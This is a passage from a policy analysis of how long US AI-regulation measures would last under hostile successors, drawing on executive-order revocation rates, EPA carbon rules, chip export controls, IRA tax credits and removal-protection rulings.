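| Contested order | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

At the recent rate, an ordinary order faces about a 22% risk of revocation at each election and has a 29% chance of surviving the next five. A contested order has about a 1% chance of surviving all five. A 90% chance would require a risk of only 2% at each election. For that, r would have to be about 0.03, meaning that only about one hostile successor in thirty would revoke the order. Nothing in the counts suggests that successors would revoke an order limiting powerful companies so rarely.

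These numbers are rough, and some of the formula's assumptions are wrong. For example, elections aren't independent. Since 1992 the White House has changed parties every time a president has completed two terms, and if that pattern holds, five elections will bring at least two changes. An ordinary order would have a 45% chance of surviving exactly two changes of party and about a 13% chance of surviving five. A contested order would have at most a 1% chance of surviving two or more.

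Using one value of r for every order causes a larger error. Suppose two thirds of orders are uncontroversial, with an r of 0.05, and the rest are contested, with an r of 0.9. The average is still about 0.33, but 57% of the orders would survive five elections, instead of the 29% expected if they all had the average r, and nearly all the survivors would be uncontroversial. The average would overstate the risk of revocation for an order that requires agencies to buy AI carefully and greatly understate it for one that requires companies to stop training. An order that has already outlasted one hostile president is also more likely to be uncontroversial, so its prospects are better than when it was signed.

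The formula also leaves out revocations that happen while the same party holds the White House, such as Trump's cancellation of his own orders. And it counts only revocation, although presidents can change a policy in other ways. Of the 2,951 orders in *Between Two Fires*, presidents revoked 972 and substantively amended 330. A president can also leave an order in place and ignore it. No procedure requires him to revoke an order before it becomes inactive, as Lowande and Poznansky note, so the official tables can list an order as in effect for years after it has become inactive.

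The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats revocation as final. According to Ballotpedia, Biden revoked Trump's October 2020 order removing job protections from some federal employees, and Trump promised in his 2024 campaign to reinstate it on his first day in office. Alston & Bird's *Executive Order Tracker* shows that Trump also rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14018, which had revoked several of Trump's earlier orders, in his second term.

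The value of reinstating a revoked policy depends on what happened while it was not in force. By early 2026, the Mexico City policy had been in effect for 23 of the previous 42 years. Its supporters can reasonably count that as a partial success, since each year of restrictions affected that year's grants. A ceiling on AI training would have achieved far less with the same record, because it needs unbroken enforcement.

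## Agency rules, which take longer to make and to undo

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, but his Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed almost twenty months to repeal Biden's main carbon rule for power plants, and it left part of the rule in place. An AI transition plan can therefore keep its limits in place longer by putting them in an agency rule instead of an executive order. How much longer is harder to say, because officials can stop enforcing a rule well before they repeal it.

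### How agencies make and repeal rules

An agency can write rules only on matters Congress has assigned to it by statute. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register with its legal basis and reasoning, takes written comments from the public, and responds to the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. The White House budget office reviews important rules and may spend up to 90 days on each. Most final rules take effect at least 30 days after publication, and people harmed by a rule can sue.

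A repeal is legally a new rule, so the agency has to go through the same steps again. Under Biden, EPA took eleven months to get its power-plant rule from published proposal to signed final version. The same process took fifteen months when the agency repealed most of the rule under Trump.

The agency also has to give reasons that a court will accept. In 1981 the Reagan administration's highway safety agency canceled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that manufacturers would mostly install belts that people could easily detach, so the rule would save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that drops a rule has to explain why, and the explanation has to address the evidence it relied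 on before and the obvious alternatives. But four justices added that a new administration is a perfectly reasonable cause for an agency to reconsider a rule. The agency doesn't have to prove its new policy is better than the old one.

The Court applied similar reasoning in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Trump's officials had tried to end DACA, a program for people who had come to the country as children. It protected about 700,000 of them from deportation. Five justices held that the department had ignored the obvious alternative of ending the program's work permits and other benefits but keeping the protection from deportation. They also held that it had failed to weigh how much people had come to rely on the program. The department could try again with better reasons, but less than five months remained before the election, and DACA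 was still running when Biden took office.

A company that had built the $100 million testing laboratory in the earlier example could use the same argument to insist that the agency consider its investment before repealing the rule. After considering it, the agency could still repeal the rule.

Administrations sometimes try to avoid a full repeal by asking a court to strike down a rule. This worked for Biden in 2021. A week before Trump left office, his EPA issued a rule that would have exempted from new carbon standards any industry producing less than 3% of national greenhouse gas emissions. Biden's EPA told the court that its predecessors had made procedural mistakes, and the court threw the rule out 82 days after EPA finalized it.

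Trump's EPA had less success with a Biden rule that tightened the national limits on soot. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused the administration's request to strike it down, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. The judges also rejected the argument by Republican states and industry groups that EPA lacked the power to issue the rule, as King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*. Procedural care therefore seems to help a rule survive, and an agency that cuts corners to finish before an inauguration makes its rule much easier for the next administration to undo.

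Congress can cancel a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses must pass a resolution by simple majority, and the president must sign it. The filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills, does not apply. Congress has about 60 of its working days to act, and if an agency finishes a rule too late in one Congress, the next Congress gets a new period of the same length. A new president and his allies, who tend to control both houses at that point, can therefore cancel rules from roughly the last five months of the previous presidency. Congress used the act to cancel one rule before 2017, sixteen in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021.

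Once Congress has canceled a rule in this way, the agency can't reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new statute authorizes it. A testing rule for frontier developers issued in the December after a lost election could be worse than no rule, since its cancellation might stop the next sympathetic president from issuing a similar one.

### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the agency had previously read it another way. Two administrations could therefore interpret the same words in opposite ways and both win in court. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's opinion counts only as far as it persuades them.

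This should make some rules more durable. If a court has held that a statute authorizes an AI testing rule, a hostile administration can't undo the rule just by reinterpreting the statute. It can still repeal the rule for policy reasons, such as cost.

But fewer rules may get that far. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, so agencies have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finished under Executive Order 14110 depended on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. Judges would have had to decide whether that law let the government demand regular reports on training runs, and they would have had no duty to defer to the department's view. A ruling against the department would have bound every later president until Congress changed the law.

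*Loper Bright* still lets Congress explicitly delegate decisions to agencies. If Amodei's proposed statute explicitly told an agency to set capability thresholds and revise them as methods improve, courts would still have to respect the agency's choices within the limits of that delegation. How long the agency's rules can last therefore depends heavily on the statute's wording.

### Three carbon rules in eleven years

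The best-documented example of rules changing with the presidency is the dispute over regulating carbon dioxide from power plants, which produce about a quarter of US greenhouse gas emissions. A running chronology by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2017) covers the dispute from 2009 to May 2026.

President Obama's EPA published the Clean Power Plan on October 23, 2015. It gave each state a target, and together the targets would have cut the power industry's emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. EPA set the targets by assuming that states could run each coal plant more cleanly and also replace some coal power with gas, wind and solar, a method called generation shifting. States and companies sued the day the plan was published. In February 2016, the Supreme Court took the very unusual step of suspending the plan before any court had decided whether it was lawful,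 and the plan never took effect.

Trump took office eleven months later. In March 2017 he signed an executive order telling agencies to review rules that burdened energy production, and EPA responded in October by proposing to repeal the plan, as the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Clean Power Plan for Existing Power Plants* explains. EPA finished the repeal in June 2019, 29 months after the inauguration. It had no need to hurry because the plan remained suspended. The Supreme Court had suspended it for as long as the lawsuit lasted, and the D.C. Circuit put the lawsuit on hold at the administration's request. Two of the circuit's judges remarked in August 2017 that this relieved EPA of its legal duty for the indefinite future.

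The replacement, the Affordable Clean Energy rule, covered only improvements that a coal plant could make on its own site. The D.C. Circuit struck it down on January 19, 2021, the day before Biden's inauguration, holding that EPA had misread the Clean Air Act. The court also rejected the reasoning behind the repeal, but it made clear a month later that Obama's plan would not come back into force, so Biden's EPA had to start again with no rule for existing plants.

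Then the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal about the plan, though no version of it was in force. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022), it held 6–3 that EPA could not base emissions caps on generation shifting. The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. EPA could still regulate carbon from power plants, but all later administrations lost one of the cheapest methods of doing so.

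Biden's EPA turned to technology that individual plants could install, chiefly equipment to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. The agency signed the new rule in April 2024, early enough to escape the Congressional Review Act. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both refused to suspend the rule, and Justice Kavanaugh noted that companies didn't have to start compliance work until June 2025. The D.C. Circuit had scheduled arguments for December 2024 but hadn't ruled when Trump returned to office. In February 2025 EPA asked the court to pause the case, and the court agreed.

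EPA planned to finish its repeal by December 2025 but missed that date by nine months. It had proposed two versions. The broader one would have removed all the carbon standards, on the grounds that fossil-fuel plants don't contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. The narrower one was based on the claim that Biden's EPA hadn't adequately shown that its standards were achievable. The repeal that EPA signed on September 14, 2026, closely matches the narrower version. It removed the guidelines for existing coal plants and the carbon-capture standards for heavily modified coal plants and certain new gas plants, according to Jones (2026), in *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits*. EPA separately proposed removing the rest on the same day, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*.

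Splitting the repeal into a narrow one and a broader one was probably prudent, because the narrow one is easier to defend in court and may survive if the broader one fails. But a later administration could more easily counter the narrow repeal by gathering better evidence that carbon capture works.

Public health and environmental groups sued on September 17, and 21 states and four cities followed on October 1, according to *EPA Power Repeal Lawsuits Test Agency Authority* (Jones, 2026). Jones had found no ruling or suspension by October 9. The states are led by Democrats, according to *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants* (Sorg, 2026). Republican-led states had similarly led the lawsuits against Obama's and Biden's rules.

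| Rule | Finished | What ended it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan (Obama) | October 2015 | Supreme Court suspension, February 2016; EPA repeal, June 2019 | 4 months; 44 months |
| Affordable Clean Energy rule (Trump) | June 2019 | D.C. Circuit ruling, January 2021 | 19 months |
| 3% threshold (Trump) | January 2021 | D.C. Circuit ruling at EPA's request, April 2021 | Under 3 months |
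| Carbon Pollution Standards (Biden) | May 2024 | Partial EPA repeal, September 2026 | 28 months |

None of these rules lasted long enough to force an existing power plant to cut its carbon emissions. A rule stays on the books for the rest of the issuing administration's time in office, plus the time the next administration needs to repeal it. Biden's rule was issued about eight months before Trump's inauguration, and its repeal was due to take effect on November 16, 2026, 22 months after the inauguration. The rule would then have been on the books for about 30 months, but its first emissions limits for existing coal plants were not due until 2030.

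An AI rule with the same dates could bind companies for longer, because a company can test a model much faster than it can rebuild a power plant. If developers had three months to comply, the rule would bind them for 27 months, assuming the new administration enforced it until the repeal was finished. If officials stopped enforcing it on inauguration day, it would bind developers for only five months.

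### The endangerment finding

In December 2009, EPA concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding formally concerned vehicle emissions and set no limits itself, but EPA used it as the legal and scientific basis for all its climate rules. Trump's first administration repealed or weakened many of those rules but left the finding in place.

His second administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the finding, proposed rescinding it that August, and did so on February 12, 2026. At the same time, EPA canceled the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from model year 2012 onward, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

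EPA's reasons for the repeal matter more for durability than the repeal itself. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) concludes that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no authority to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases in response to global climate change. It also argues that vehicle standards would make no material difference to the harms identified in 2009. EPA dropped the other grounds it had proposed.

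If EPA had argued only that the standards cost too much, a later administration could have redone the cost analysis and restored them. But EPA argues that the statute gives it no power to set them, and if the courts agree, a later EPA won't be able to restore them without a new act of Congress. The Harvard program expects that such a ruling would also stop future administrations from using the Act to regulate other major sources, including power plants. EPA's September 2026 proposal would rescind the separate findings for power plants, and CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* reported that the administration's action could constrain later administrations.

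An administration that opposes regulation can aim for a more permanent result than one that favors it. If a court upholds a rule, the next president may still repeal it, but if an administration persuades the court that the statute doesn't allow the rule, later presidents can't use that statute to bring it back. The same could happen with AI if an agency stretched an old statute to cover frontier models and a later administration persuaded the Supreme Court that the statute didn't reach that far.

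EPA hasn't won yet. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and EPA has to explain why that decision doesn't settle the matter. It is also short of time. Opponents first sued on February 18, 2026. In April the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main briefs, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) by Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the rescission. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause, arguing that after the proposal EPA had replaced the analysis behind its claim about vehicle standards, and that the final version used methods and data it hadn't disclosed before. Menton calls this reason "beyond trivial" in a second post, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

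Menton, a partisan, suspects the court will let the case drag on until a Democratic president can take office in 2029 and reverse course. He can't know the judges' motives, but delay would help the challengers, just as it helped Trump's EPA while Obama's plan stayed suspended from 2017 to 2019. If the case is still open in January 2029, a new administration could begin rewriting the rule and ask the court to pause the case.

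### Emissions fell without the rule

Justice Kagan pointed out in her June 2022 dissent in *West Virginia* that market forces alone had brought the power industry to the Clean Power Plan's national target. The industry got there at least eight years before the plan's deadline, even though the plan had never been in force. Cheap natural gas had displaced a great deal of coal, and wind and solar power had become much cheaper.

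This could give planners some comfort, since a rule's goal can sometimes be met even after the rule is lost. The threat of regulation may also have discouraged some companies from investing in coal, though it's hard to say how much. The outcome also suggests that Obama's target was modest. The plan his supporters and opponents fought over for years would probably have changed national emissions very little.

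The example is less reassuring for AI, because the power industry had a commercial reason to do roughly what the rule required. AI developers have some commercial reasons to test their models, since customers don't want a product that leaks their data or deletes their files. They have much weaker reasons to delay a profitable model for months while outsiders check whether it might escape control, especially if a competitor won't wait. Later carbon rules may also have mattered more than that one did. EPA (2026) projects that repealing the power-plant standards will save $310 billion and increase coal production for power plants more than tenfold, presumably compared with production under Biden's rule.

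### AI chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips are the closest thing the United States has to a lasting federal rule on frontier AI. Biden's administration began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Trump's has kept the controls but changed them substantially. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes the rules and grants licenses to export controlled goods.

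The export controls have lasted mainly because both parties want to keep advanced computing power from China's military, and because presidents like being able to use the controls in bargaining. Procedural protection doesn't explain this, because in 2018 Congress exempted export controls from the usual notice-and-comment requirements and from most court review. BIS can therefore change them almost as quickly as a president can sign an order. Power-plant rules had far more procedural protection but didn't last nearly as well. This contrast fits Lowande and Poznansky's finding about disagreement between presidents.

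BIS has repeatedly revised its export controls on chips. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections, and in October 2023 BIS removed the connection test and restricted those chips too. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips around the world under a system of country tiers. The rule also put new controls on the weights of certain AI models.

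In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would write a new one. It then left the old rule formally in place for eighteen months, so companies trying to comply couldn't be sure what the law required. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about which parts were still valid, since some had restated earlier guidance.

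Policy then moved in both directions within a single year. In January 2026 the administration eased the licensing rules for selling some advanced chips to China by reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In June it required a license for certain Anthropic models, and in November BIS tightened the chip controls again.

The November rule deals with a gap in the earlier ones, which governed where companies could ship chips but did much less to control who used them afterwards. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them in, say, Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing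 performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, nearly fifty times the cluster size that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

The rule includes some protection against evasion. Operators have to count linked data centers together if they work as one, so they can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several buildings. The requirement also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. BIS added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers, because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China.

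At the same time, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights. But the new rule covers American chips in data centers around the world, which was much of the purpose of Biden's rule, though the two work quite differently.

BIS used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on November 19, 2026, the day it was published, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS was formally responsible for it. An AI regulator would often need to act this quickly to keep its thresholds current, but a successor could loosen them just as quickly.

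Under the rule, data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of those arrangements are contestable. Some operators may have signed contracts during the eighteen months after the government disowned one rule and before it wrote the next.

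## Acts of Congress: hard to repeal, easier to starve

A statute protects an AI transition plan better than an executive order or an agency rule does, because a president can't repeal it alone. To repeal a law, both houses of Congress have to pass a new bill, and the president has to sign it or two thirds of each house have to override a veto. Because of the filibuster, most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. One party rarely has 60 seats, so opponents of a law usually need votes from the party that supports it.

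The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a simple majority can change, as majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. It also doesn't apply to budget reconciliation, a procedure for passing tax and spending changes with a simple majority. Each provision in a reconciliation bill has to change federal spending or revenue, and that change can't be merely incidental to another policy. A party with a bare majority therefore couldn't normally use reconciliation to repeal a duty to test frontier models, but it could cut the testing agency's funding and probably reduce the fine for skipping the tests to zero.

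Congress has used reconciliation at least twice to remove the penalty for breaking a rule while leaving the rule in place. In 2017 Republicans cut the tax penalty for going without health insurance to zero but kept the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy it. In 2025 they did much the same with fuel-economy standards. Carmakers must still meet the standards, but the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* explains that they no longer face federal fines for missing them. The change also hurt companies that had exceeded the standards. Tesla earned $595 million worldwide in the first quarter of 2025 from selling regulatory credits to other carmakers, and American carmakers that face no fines have little reason to buy them.

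Hollowing out a law means leaving it in place while removing its money, staff or enforcement. This often takes fewer votes than repeal, and sometimes none.

### Which laws Congress repeals

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa followed landmark laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed at least one provision. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he reports that the risk of such a repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then steadily falls. If AI laws follow this pattern, one passed in 2027 would be most likely to lose a provision to repeal around 2037, when many transition plans would still depend on the law.

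Party control also affects the risk of repeal. Ragusa estimates that divided government lowers the risk by 25%, and that the risk is 20% lower if the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber. He also found that laws passed under divided government last longer, though the difference appears only over a long period.

The longer a law is, the more likely Congress is to repeal at least one provision, but the rest of the law can stay in force. In 2010 Ragusa estimated a 52% to 59% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of the Affordable Care Act, largely because he guessed that the law had 1,300 provisions. In 2011 Congress repealed a requirement that businesses file extra tax forms about their suppliers, and the health insurance system carried on as before.

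Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) describes their main finding that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has recently regained control after a long time in the minority. Republicans met both conditions in 1995. Ragusa and Birkhead estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in Republican unity increased the probability of repeal by 208%. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed.

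Federal programs can also end without a high-profile repeal vote. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the domestic programs that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. It found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected whether a program survived and how much money it received.

The Affordable Care Act is the best-known law to have survived repeated attempts at repeal. In its first decade it withstood more than 70 attempts in Congress and more than 2,000 legal challenges, along with what Scheffler (2024) calls sabotage by the first Trump administration. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2017 and still failed to repeal most of it (Ragusa and Birkhead, *Congress in Reverse*). The last serious attempt that summer lost in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. If one more senator had supported it, the vice president's tie-breaking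 vote would have kept the repeal effort going, so the law's survival is weaker evidence of durability than the number of failed attempts suggests.

### The clean-energy tax credits

Biden's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and energy efficiency. Democrats passed it through reconciliation without any Republican votes, so a Republican majority could cut it back the same way. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, January 2025) valued the act's incentives at up to $730 billion over ten years and identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, partly because of the money going to their districts.

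Biden's officials had hoped for that. About 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts, according to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*. In December 2024 Biden predicted that Trump would "have trouble" reversing the policy.

Trump had less trouble cutting the credits than Biden expected. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking colleagues to make only targeted changes to them. Two months later the House voted 215–214 to wind them down early. One switched vote would have defeated the bill, but Grist reported that 20 of the 21 voted for it. In the Senate, three Republicans voted against the bill and the vice president had to break a tie. *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it* (Olorunnipa) found that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 congressional districts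 due to gain most from the manufacturing credit, and all 17 supported the bill. Trump signed it on July 4, 2025, less than three years after Biden signed the climate law.

How the cuts were put to a vote probably mattered as much as where the money went. They were part of a huge tax and immigration bill, so a Republican who wanted to save a local battery factory had to oppose the president's main legislative goal. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticized the bill, Trump repeatedly attacked him in public, and Tillis announced that he wouldn't run again. CSIS contrasts this with a separate House vote on solar tariffs in 2023, when 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans broke with their parties. Each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood of a vote for the tariffs, which protected those factories from imports. An AI agency that would survive a separate vote might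 still lose its budget in a bill about something else.

The case only partly fits the research on repeals. The credits were tax provisions and Republicans were unusually united, but they hadn't been out of power for long. They had been in the minority in each chamber for four of the previous ten years.

They did not repeal everything either. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) compares two sets of estimates from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation for fiscal years 2026 to 2033. The table combines closely related credits.

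| Credit | Savings from full repeal (2023 estimate) | Savings from the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Older credits, for power plants begun before 2025 | $105.9 billion | None |
| New clean-electricity credits | $115.7 billion | $152.2 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | $24.9 billion | None |
| Carbon capture | $27.6 billion | Costs rise by $10.9 billion |
| Clean-energy manufacturing | $100.8 billion | $48.8 billion |

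Cutting the electricity credits appears to save more than abolishing them would have because the committee changed its methods or assumptions between the estimates. Taken at face value, the 2025 law saved about half as much on these credits as full repeal would have. To qualify for the credit, wind and solar projects had to start construction before July 5, 2026, or start producing power before 2028. Other clean power plants can still get the full credit if they start construction before 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA*. Republicans kept the subsidies for technologies they liked, much as Trump's officials kept the parts of Executive Order 14110 that suited them.

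Companies kept building clean energy anyway. Solar, wind and batteries made up more than 90% of the power plants that opened in 2025, according to *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ law was supposed to kill clean energy. It didn’t* (McCarthy and Krawczyk, 2026). Demand for electricity was rising, partly because of data centers, and gas plants faced delays of several years. But the article also cites an estimate that the country will build less than half as much clean energy from 2025 to 2035 as it would have with the credits. In April 2026 a small group of Republicans introduced a bill to remove the new deadlines, according to *Another PTC/ITC Extension for Wind/Solar* (2026) by the American Energy Alliance, which opposes the bill.

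### A tax credit with an expiry date

The older wind credit needed regular renewal, which made wind farm construction uneven. Congress created the credit in 1992 to pay wind farms for each kilowatt-hour they generate in their first ten years, but only farms that opened before a deadline could claim it. From 1999 to 2004 Congress let the credit expire three times and restored it retroactively some months later, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012). Developers rushed to finish before each deadline. Brown's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (2012) notes that installations fell steeply in 2000, 2002 and 2004. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* puts the drops after expiry at between 76% and 93%.

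One of the worst falls came in 2013, when companies installed only 1,087 megawatts of wind power, down 92% from 13,131 in 2012. Investment fell from $25 billion to $2 billion, according to the American Clean Power Association's *The Latest Wind Energy Information*. Yet Congress had renewed the credit in the first days of January 2013, so companies could claim it for almost all of the year.

The damage came from the uncertainty beforehand. A wind farm takes 12 to 18 months to develop, and in 2012 nobody knew whether a farm that opened the following year would qualify for the credit, so developers ordered fewer turbines. In mid-2012, Brown collected forecasts that installations would fall to between 2,000 and 4,000 megawatts in 2013 even if Congress extended the credit. The industry recovered quickly after the extension. *Desperately Seeking Stability* (Breaking Energy, 2014) reports that it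 had more than 12,000 megawatts under construction by the end of 2013.

Barradale (2010) argues in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment* that the slumps don't prove wind power couldn't survive without the subsidy. A developer who expects Congress to bring the credit back has a good reason to wait, even if the project would make money without it.

Congress could make up for a lapse in the wind credit by paying companies retroactively, but if a limit on AI lapsed, it couldn't prevent training that had already happened.

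An expiry date also removes the main advantage of a statute. Supporters of a permanent law can usually protect it from repeal by controlling one chamber or the presidency. If the law has an expiry date, its opponents can block renewal by controlling just one of these.

### Yucca Mountain and the yearly budget

A permanent law can still stall if it needs new funding every year. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as the only candidate site for permanently storing the country's used nuclear fuel. It approved the site in 2002 over the objections of Nevada's governor, and the Energy Department applied for a license in 2008. President Obama and Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, opposed the project. In 2010 the administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress soon stopped funding the work.

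Supporters of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review because the law still required one. But the commission had only about $11 million left, far too little to finish the review. In 2017 Trump asked Congress for $120 million to restart the project, but Congress didn't provide it. By 2025 Congress had neither repealed its choice of the site nor funded construction there, and the government had paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste.

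Reid and Obama needed the House to agree before they could repeal the 1987 decision, but they could defund the project just by keeping money for it out of the final budget. Opponents of an AI testing agency that depends on yearly appropriations could likewise defund it without the votes to abolish it.

Congress can give an agency a permanent source of money, but a later majority can reduce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress each year. The 2025 law that cut the energy credits also lowered the bureau's funding cap by nearly half. Money that Congress has approved may also go unspent. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit over it continued, days before the authority to spend the money expired.

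### Laws that officials don't enforce

In April 2024, large majorities of both parties passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. Three days later, on his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the delay through the rest of the year. He had no power to repeal the law or change its deadline, but Apple and Google put the app back in their stores within a month.

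Courts rarely force the government to act in such cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can hold hearings or cut other budgets, but it may not do so if the president's allies control it.

Non-enforcement gives companies less security than repeal does. The government generally has five years to seek civil fines, which is longer than a presidential term, so a developer that skipped a compulsory test in 2029 might be fined for it in 2033. The risk was serious enough in TikTok's case that the Justice Department sent Apple and Google letters giving up any claims against them. It's unclear whether such letters would bind a later administration.

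Officials can also use a law's own procedures against its purpose. In the year after Trump signed the 2025 law, wind and solar developers could still claim their credits if they met its construction deadlines, but many also needed federal permits. McCarthy and Krawczyk describe an administration blockade on those permits and cite a Wood Mackenzie estimate that permitting policies put 92 gigawatts of projects at risk. A testing agency could similarly undermine the law it administers by approving every model after a token check or by never finishing its reviews.

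### Can Congress protect an AI agency from the president?

For most of the past century, Congress tried to keep some regulators independent by limiting the president's power to fire them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition laws, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. The statute allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

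In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging wrongdoing. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, she lost 6–3 at the Supreme Court. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

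An AI regulator would almost certainly fall under the same rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". That includes writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. An agency that set capability thresholds and blocked training runs would do much the same work as the FTC.

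On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which the Court traces to the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second Bank. The 5–4 decision let Lisa Cook keep her seat while her case continued in the lower courts, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception. Supporters of an independent AI agency could ask the same question, but they can't cite a comparable history of AI regulation.

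The ruling does less damage to Amodei's plan than to plans for an independent commission. His plan is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has a single administrator and belongs to the Transportation Department. The FAA has kept its authority under presidents of both parties without FTC-style independence, probably because neither party wants planes to crash. It's much less clear that both parties will see untested AI models the same way.

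The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has: Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, detailed procedures for its decisions, a minimum number of members for any vote, and a supermajority requirement. If each party holds some of the seats, a supermajority rule may leave the president's appointees needing at least one vote from the other party.

A president can weaken these tools by firing an agency's members. Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC, leaving only Republicans, so a supermajority rule that counted only the remaining members would not have stopped him. The rule would have to count all the seats, including empty ones. A president who wanted an agency to do nothing could also fire enough members to leave it unable to vote.

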